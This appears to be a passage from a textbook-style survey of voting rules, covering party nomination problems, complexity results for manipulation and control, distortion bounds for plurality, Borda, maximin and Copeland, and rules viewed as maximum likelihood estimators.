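Parties change the list of candidates by choosing nominees. In the model Cechlárová and Schlotter use, each party nominates one of its potential candidates and knows how every voter ranks all the potential candidates. A candidate is a necessary president if they win no matter whom the other parties nominate.

Suppose b and c belong to one party in the 36-voter election, d and e belong to another, and a runs alone. If the first party nominates c, then c beats a and either of the second party's candidates head to head, so c is a necessary president under maximin and Copeland. c is also a necessary president under Borda, although Borda elects b when all five run. Under plurality, a is a necessary president, with 16 or 17 first places whichever candidates the two parties nominate.

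Cechlárová and Schlotter prove that deciding whether a candidate is a necessary president is easy for Borda, maximin and Copeland with any alpha. For k-approval and k-veto it is coNP-complete, even if no party has more than two potential candidates. This reverses the usual pattern, in which plurality and veto are the easy rules. Under Borda and Copeland, each nominee adds a fixed amount to one candidate's lead over another, so one can choose the most damaging nominee from each party separately. Under plurality, the effect of a nominee depends on who else is running.

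Finding out whether a party has any chance of winning can be harder. *Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* (2025) considers whether a party can win for at least one choice of nominees by all the parties. With only two voters, this is NP-complete for every alpha below 1 but easy for Llull's rule. Under Llull's rule, a nominee wins alone in such an election exactly when they beat every other nominee, so it is enough to check that each rival party has a candidate whom the nominee beats.

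### Results by rule and problem

In this table, "hard" means NP-hard or coNP-hard, *k* is a fixed number of at least 2, and the rows on control and bribery concern attempts to make a preferred candidate win.

| Problem | Plurality | k-approval | Veto | Borda | Maximin | Copeland-alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | easy | easy | easy | easy | easy | easy |
| One manipulator | easy | easy | easy | easy | easy | easy |
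| Coalition | easy | easy | easy | hard | hard | hard; 1/2 unsettled |
| Weighted coalition | easy | hard | hard | hard | hard from four candidates | hard from four candidates |
| Possible winner | easy | hard | easy | hard | hard | hard |
| Necessary winner | easy | easy | easy | easy | easy | hard |
| Necessary president | hard | hard | hard | easy | easy | easy |
| Adding voters | easy | easy up to *k* = 3, then hard | easy | hard | hard | hard |
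| Deleting candidates | hard | hard | hard | hard | easy | hard |
| Bribery | easy | easy for *k* = 2, then hard | easy | hard | hard | hard |
| Bits needed, by order of growth | *n* log *m* | at most *n* log *m* | at most *n* log *m* | *nm* log *m* | *nm* to *nm* log *m* | *nm* log *m* |

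## Which rule best serves voters' welfare or finds a correct answer

The comparisons so far mostly judge rules by the conditions they satisfy, but rules can also be judged by whom they elect. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, distinguish two views of what voting is for. On one view, voters want different things, and the winner should leave them as well off as possible overall. On the other, some candidates are objectively better than others, and ballots are voters' fallible attempts to identify the better ones.

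### Welfare when each voter's utilities add up to one

In 2006 Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced distortion, which measures how much welfare a rule can lose because it sees only rankings. Suppose each voter has a utility of zero or more for every candidate, these utilities add up to 1, and the voter ranks the candidates in order of utility. A candidate's welfare W is the total of its utilities over all voters. The distortion of a rule is the largest possible value of

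W(best candidate) / W(elected candidate)

over all elections and all utilities that fit the ballots. A distortion of 4 would guarantee at least a quarter of the best possible welfare.

Plurality's distortion is of order *m*², and no other deterministic rule has distortion of a lower order, according to *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, a survey by Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021). The upper bound holds because the plurality winner has at least *n*/*m* first-place votes, and each voter's utility for their favorite is at least 1/*m*. The winner's welfare is therefore at least *n*/*m*², while no candidate's can exceed *n*.

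The other rules have no bound. Suppose three voters cast the ballots awcd, cwda and dwac. Candidate w has six Borda points to four for each rival, beats every rival by 2 to 1 and has no last places, so w wins under Borda, 2-approval, veto, maximin and Copeland. But each voter might give their favorite a utility of 1 and everyone else 0, in which case w's total utility is 0.

This result is a weak argument for plurality because it depends on allowing a second choice to be worthless to every voter. In this model only a first place guarantees any utility, which gives an advantage to plurality because it counts only first places.

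### Welfare as distance

The metric version of distortion restricts the preferences that voters can have. Voters and candidates are points in a space, which might represent political positions or places on a map. A voter's cost for a candidate is the distance between them, and voters rank nearer candidates higher. Distances obey the triangle inequality, which says that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. A candidate's social cost C is the sum of its distances to all voters, and distortion is now the largest possible value of

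C(elected candidate) / C(best candidate)

The rule still sees only the ballots.

Suppose a town must choose one of five sites for a library. Four are side by side in the center, and the fifth, x, is 2 km away. Eighty voters live in the center, and 20 of them favor each central site. Another 21 live halfway to x and rank it first. Plurality chooses x, although 80 of the 101 voters rank it last. The total distance to x is 80 × 2 + 21 = 181 km, which is 8.6 times the 21 km total for any central site. This ratio approaches 9 as the number of voters favoring x approaches 20.

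A general formula explains the number. If a share *p* of the voters rank x above y, then

C(x) ≤ (2/*p* − 1) × C(y)

To prove it, let D be the distance between x and y. The *pn* voters who rank x above y are each at least D/2 from y, so C(y) is at least *pn*D/2. The other (1 − *p*)*n* voters are each at most D further from x than from y, so C(x) is at most C(y) + (1 − *p*)*n*D. Combining the two inequalities gives the formula.

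With *m* candidates, a plurality winner has at least 1/*m* of the first places, so its total distance from the voters is at most 2*m* − 1 times that of the best candidate. A candidate who wins a head-to-head contest has a total distance at most three times the loser's, so a Condorcet winner's total distance is always at most three times the best candidate's.

Borda's bound is also 2*m* − 1. A ballot that ranks x above y gives x a lead of at most *m* − 1 points, while any other ballot gives y a lead of at least one, so a Borda winner x needs at least 1/*m* of the voters to rank it above y. Clones can bring the ratio close to this limit. In an earlier example, nine clones elected b although only ten of 100 voters preferred b to a. If the other 90 voters are at a's position, b and its clones are 2 km away, and the ten are halfway between, the voters' distances total 190 km to b and 10 km to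 a, a ratio of 19.

Maximin does little better in the worst case. Some candidate is ranked first by at least *n*/*m* voters, so at least that many prefer it to each rival. The maximin winner must therefore also have at least *n*/*m* votes against each rival, which limits its distortion to at most 2*m* − 1. In the library example, suppose 28 voters live halfway to x instead of 21, and both groups of voters split evenly between four rotations of the same order of the central sites. Each central site then loses to another by 81 to 27, while x has 28 votes against each, so maximin chooses x, whose total distance from the voters is 6.7 times the minimum. With *m* candidates, similar examples come arbitrarily close to 2*m* − 3. They all need a majority cycle, because maximin elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, and its distortion is then at most 3.

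Under veto, and under *k*-approval when *k* is at least 2, there is no bound on the ratio of the winner's total distance to the smallest possible total. Suppose 35 voters live next to site a, and all other sites are 1 km away, next to a 36th voter, who ranks a last. If the 35 all rank w second and the 36th ranks it first, w has 36 approvals and a has 35. Any site except a has a total distance of 35 km, compared with 1 km for a, and the ratio grows with the number of voters.

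Anshelevich and colleagues report Skowron and Elkind's proof that the distortion of every positional scoring rule grows with the number of candidates, *m*, at least as fast as the square root of log *m*.

### Copeland's bound of 5

Copeland's distortion is 5 for any number of candidates. As noted earlier, a Copeland winner x either beats the best candidate y or beats some z who beats y. (Ties can replace wins throughout.) If x beats y, the factor is at most 3. Otherwise, applying the formula twice gives a bound of 3 × 3 = 9, but a closer look at the distances lowers it to 5. Let D be the distance from x to y, and E the distance from z to y.

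1. Voters who rank z above y are at least E/2 from y.
2. Voters who rank x above z are at least (D − E)/2 from y. A voter at distance *t* from y is at most *t* + E from z, and so at most *t* + E from x. The route from x to y through this voter is therefore at most 2*t* + E long, and it can't be shorter than D.
3. Voters who do both rank x above y, so they are at least D/2 from y, which is the sum of the distances in steps 1 and 2.
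4. Each group contains at least half of the voters. Together they make C(y) at least *n*D/4. (If E is larger than D, the voters in step 1 are enough.)
5. No voter is more than D further from x than from y, so C(x) ≤ C(y) + *n*D ≤ 5 × C(y).

*A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) points out that the bound covers every rule that chooses from the uncovered set.

An example with 101 voters comes close to 5. Fifty rank yxz, 50 rank zyx and one ranks xzy. Candidate x beats z by 51 to 50, z beats y by 51 to 50, and y beats x by 100 to 1, so all three tie under Copeland. Place y in the middle of a straight road, with x and z 2 km away on either side. The first 50 voters live at y, the next 50 live halfway between y and z, and the last has a 2 km journey to each candidate. The voters' distances to x total 252 km, and their distances to y total 52 km. If the tie-break favors x,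 Copeland elects a candidate whose total distance is 4.8 times the lowest. Borda elects y, and maximin has y and z tied for first, because both rules take into account the size of x's defeat.

### The best possible bounds

No rule that picks a single winner without a lottery can have a metric distortion below 3. Suppose half of the voters prefer a to b, half prefer b to a, and the rule elects a. If b's supporters are located exactly at b and a's supporters are halfway between the two candidates, the voters' total distance to a is three times their total distance to b.

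Anshelevich and coauthors conjectured in 2015 that some rule achieves a distortion of 3, and Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved it in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020). Kizilkaya and Kempe later found a simpler rule, Plurality Veto. Each candidate starts with one point for each voter who ranks them first. Voters then take turns removing a point from their least favorite candidate who still has points, and the last candidate with a point wins. In the library example, x starts with 21 points, but voters in the center soon remove them.

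Copeland still has the lowest distortion of the deterministic rules that predate this line of research, according to *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026). *k-Approval Veto* (2025) measures a winner by its distance from the median voter, or from a voter at some higher percentile, instead of by its total distance from all voters. Copeland and Plurality Veto both achieve the best possible bound on this measure, which is 5.

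Lotteries can do better than 3 on average. In the two-candidate example, a coin toss has an expected cost twice that of the best candidate. The best known lower bound for lotteries is 2.11264. In 2026, two independent papers lowered the upper bound to 2.5, and Cai and colleagues then lowered it to 2.1248, with an analysis whose main ideas came from the AI models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A lottery that uses only pairwise totals cannot get below 3, according to *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* (2023).

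The best possible bound on distortion also depends on how much information the ballots contain. *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting* (Sun and Zhu, 2026) shows that it is *m* − 1 when voters name only their top two of *m* candidates, for *m* ≥ 6. With ten candidates, the best bound is 19 if voters name one candidate, 9 if they name two and 3 if they rank all ten.

### When voters make random errors

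Both versions of distortion so far assume that a voter who barely prefers x to y ranks x higher with certainty. Alipour and Goyal drop this assumption. In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each voter adds a random error to every utility before ranking the candidates. A voter with utilities u(x) and u(y) ranks x above y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−beta × (u(x) − u(y))))

where a higher beta, which is at least 1, means less noise. If beta is 5, a utility gap of 1 produces the right order 99 percent of the time, and a gap of 0.2 does so 73 percent of the time. In a large electorate, the size of a majority therefore contains some information about how strongly voters feel.

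This removes the problem in the example with w. Suppose a third of a large electorate assigns utility 1 to a, another third to c and the last third to d, and all other utilities are 0. The two thirds who don't support a now split evenly between a and w, while nearly all of a's supporters rank a above w. So w gets only about a third of the votes against each rival and becomes the Condorcet loser.

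Alipour and Goyal prove that Borda and Copeland both have a distortion of at most

beta × (1 + e^(−beta)) / (1 − e^(−beta))

however many candidates there are. For beta = 5, this is about 5.07. For large beta, each rule has examples in which its distortion is close to beta, so the bound is nearly exact for both.

Plurality's distortion is at least about *m*/2 or e^beta/2, whichever is smaller. Suppose beta is 5 and there are 100 candidates. Two percent of voters give candidate w a utility of 1 and every other candidate 0, while the remaining voters do the reverse. Candidate w gets about 1.2 percent of the first places and the other 99 get about 1 percent each, so plurality elects w, whose welfare is 1/49 of any rival's. Plurality's distortion also has an upper bound, but that bound grows with the number of candidates or exponentially with beta.

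Alipour and Goyal conclude that neither Borda nor Copeland dominates the other in the worst case, though the two rules could still differ in typical elections. The bound grows without limit as the noise disappears, as expected from the original model. Another weakness, which they acknowledge, is that voters respond to differences in utility while distortion measures ratios. If everyone gives one candidate a utility of 0.1 and another 0.01, the first is ten times better, but with beta at 5 the second still gets 39 percent of the vote.

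The paper also considers language models trained on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. Some training methods combine these comparisons in much the same way as Borda, and the new bound gives them a welfare guarantee.

### Why the order of the rules changes

The table collects the distortion bounds for elections with four or more candidates. A dash means that Alipour and Goyal give no bound.

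| Rule | Utilities adding up to 1 | Distances | Utilities with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | order *m*² | 2*m* − 1 | at least about half of *m* or e^beta |
| k-approval (*k* ≥ 2) and veto | unbounded | unbounded | – |
| Borda | unbounded | 2*m* − 1 | about beta |
| Maximin | unbounded | 2*m* − 3 to 2*m* − 1 | – |
| Copeland | unbounded | 5 | about beta |

How the rules rank depends on what a vote for x over y shows about the voter's preferences. If each voter's utilities add up to 1, it may show nothing useful unless x is the voter's first choice. If preferences are based on distance, it shows that the voter's distance from y is at least half the distance between x and y, so a majority for x guarantees that the voters' total distance from y is substantial. If votes contain random errors, large majorities are evidence of strong preferences, which helps Borda.

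*Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024) finds that when votes are noisy, Copeland's metric distortion falls, while that of Plurality Veto, the best rule without noise, grows with the number of candidates. It also concludes that the standard metric model overstates how badly Borda performs.

In *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (2023), voters care about each other and rank candidates by a mixture of their own utility and the average utility of all voters. If average utility has a weight of at least *g*, maximin's distortion is at most *m*(1 − *g*)/*g* + 1, which is *m* + 1 when *g* = 1/2. By the same reasoning, when *g* = 1/2 the winner of a head-to-head contest has at least a third of the loser's welfare. A Copeland winner either beats each other candidate directly or beats someone who does, so Copeland's distortion is at most 9, however many candidates there are.

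These numbers don't predict how much welfare an ordinary election loses. They support choosing Copeland over maximin to protect against the worst case when preferences resemble distances, but the two rules can elect different candidates only when there is no Condorcet winner.

### Voting as a search for the correct answer

Condorcet believed that one choice is objectively best for society and that voters sometimes misjudge which it is, as Young (1990) explains in *Condorcet's theory of voting*. If there are two options and each voter independently has the same probability *p* above 1/2 of picking the better one, the probability that majority rule picks it approaches 1 as the electorate grows. With *p* = 0.6, this probability is 65 percent for three voters and about 98 percent for 101.

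With more candidates, we can ask which answer would make the observed ballots most probable. This answer, the maximum likelihood estimate, depends on a noise model, which gives the probability of each ballot for each possible correct answer. Conitzer and Sandholm asked which voting rules always return such an estimate under some noise model in which voters err independently and with the same probabilities.

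Every positional scoring rule does. Suppose the probability that a voter puts the best candidate in place *k* is proportional to 2^(sk), where sk is the score for that place. Because the voters are independent, the probability of the whole profile is the product of these terms. If x is the best candidate, it is proportional to

2^(total score of x)

The candidate with the highest score is therefore the most likely to be best. Any number above 1 could replace 2.

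The model shows what each rule assumes about voters' errors. With five candidates, these are the probabilities that a ballot puts the best candidate in each place:

| Rule | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Borda | 16/31 | 8/31 | 4/31 | 2/31 | 1/31 |
| Veto | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 |

Under plurality's model, a voter who doesn't rank the best candidate first is equally likely to rank it in any other position. Under veto's model, voters can do no more than avoid ranking it last. Borda's model is the most plausible of the three, with the best candidate half as likely to be in each position as in the one above it. All three models treat the order of the remaining candidates as random.

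Copeland and maximin are not maximum likelihood estimates under any model of this kind. When voters are independent, the probability of two electorates' ballots together is the product of the probabilities of each electorate's ballots. So if b is the most likely answer given each electorate's ballots separately, it is also the most likely answer for the merged electorate. Any maximum likelihood estimate under such a model therefore satisfies a form of reinforcement, which Copeland and maximin violate. The example of the association with two branches showed this violation for maximin.

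In Conitzer and Sandholm's example for Copeland, the rule ranks five candidates a, b, c, d, e, without ties, in each of two electorates. When the electorates merge, b moves ahead of a because large majorities in one electorate outweigh some narrow opposing majorities in the other. Since the two electorates agreed on the whole ranking, Copeland isn't an estimate of the correct ranking either. Their example for maximin shows the same for that rule.

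*Rationalizations of Voting Rules*, a chapter in the handbook of Brandt and colleagues, adds a converse for rules that estimate the best candidate. If the noise model depends only on where voters rank that candidate, the neutral rules that can result are exactly the scoring rules.

### When Borda is the better estimator

In Condorcet's own noise model, each voter compares every pair of candidates, making each comparison independently and getting it right with probability *p* above 1/2. A voter's comparisons can therefore form a cycle. One common fix assumes that voters who reach a cycle start again until they have a consistent ranking. Kemeny's rule then returns the ranking most likely to be correct.

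The top candidate in the most likely ranking need not be the candidate most likely to be best. Many less likely rankings may share a different top candidate, and their combined probability can be larger. Young estimated this probability by treating the correct results of different pairs as independent. Let r = *p*/(1 − *p*). Young's estimate picks the candidate x for whom the product of

1 + r^(margin of y over x)

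over all rivals y is smallest.

When *p* is close to 1/2, a single vote is weak evidence, and the evidence from different contests roughly adds up. The product is then smallest for the candidate with the highest sum of margins, the Borda winner. When *p* is close to 1, even a small majority is nearly conclusive, so further votes for a candidate who is already ahead add little, while every defeat counts heavily against the loser. The estimate is then the candidate whose losing margins have the smallest sum. *Rationalizations of Voting Rules* points out that this rule differs from maximin, which considers only each candidate's largest defeat. Young seems to have suggested that the two were the same.

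In the 36-voter election, b is the best estimate when *p* is below about 0.536, and d is the best above that. Candidate b has the highest Borda score, but its losing margins add up to 8, compared with 4 for d. When the two are level, each has about a 6.7 percent chance of beating all four rivals in the correct comparisons, only slightly above the 6.25 percent chance before anyone votes.

The result is similar when only consistent rankings are allowed as correct answers. According to *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012), the Borda winner is the most likely best candidate when the noise is high enough. When voters are nearly always right, the best estimate is a candidate at the top of a Kemeny ranking. In the 36-voter election, the rankings bcade and dbcae tie under Kemeny's rule, so the best estimate could be either b or d.

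The accuracy argument therefore favors Borda for a large group of poorly informed but independent voters who want to find the single best option. It is weaker when voters share sources of information, because they are then likely to make the same errors. Conitzer and Sandholm also prove that if votes are not assumed to be independent, every voting rule, including Copeland and maximin, is a maximum likelihood estimator under some noise model.
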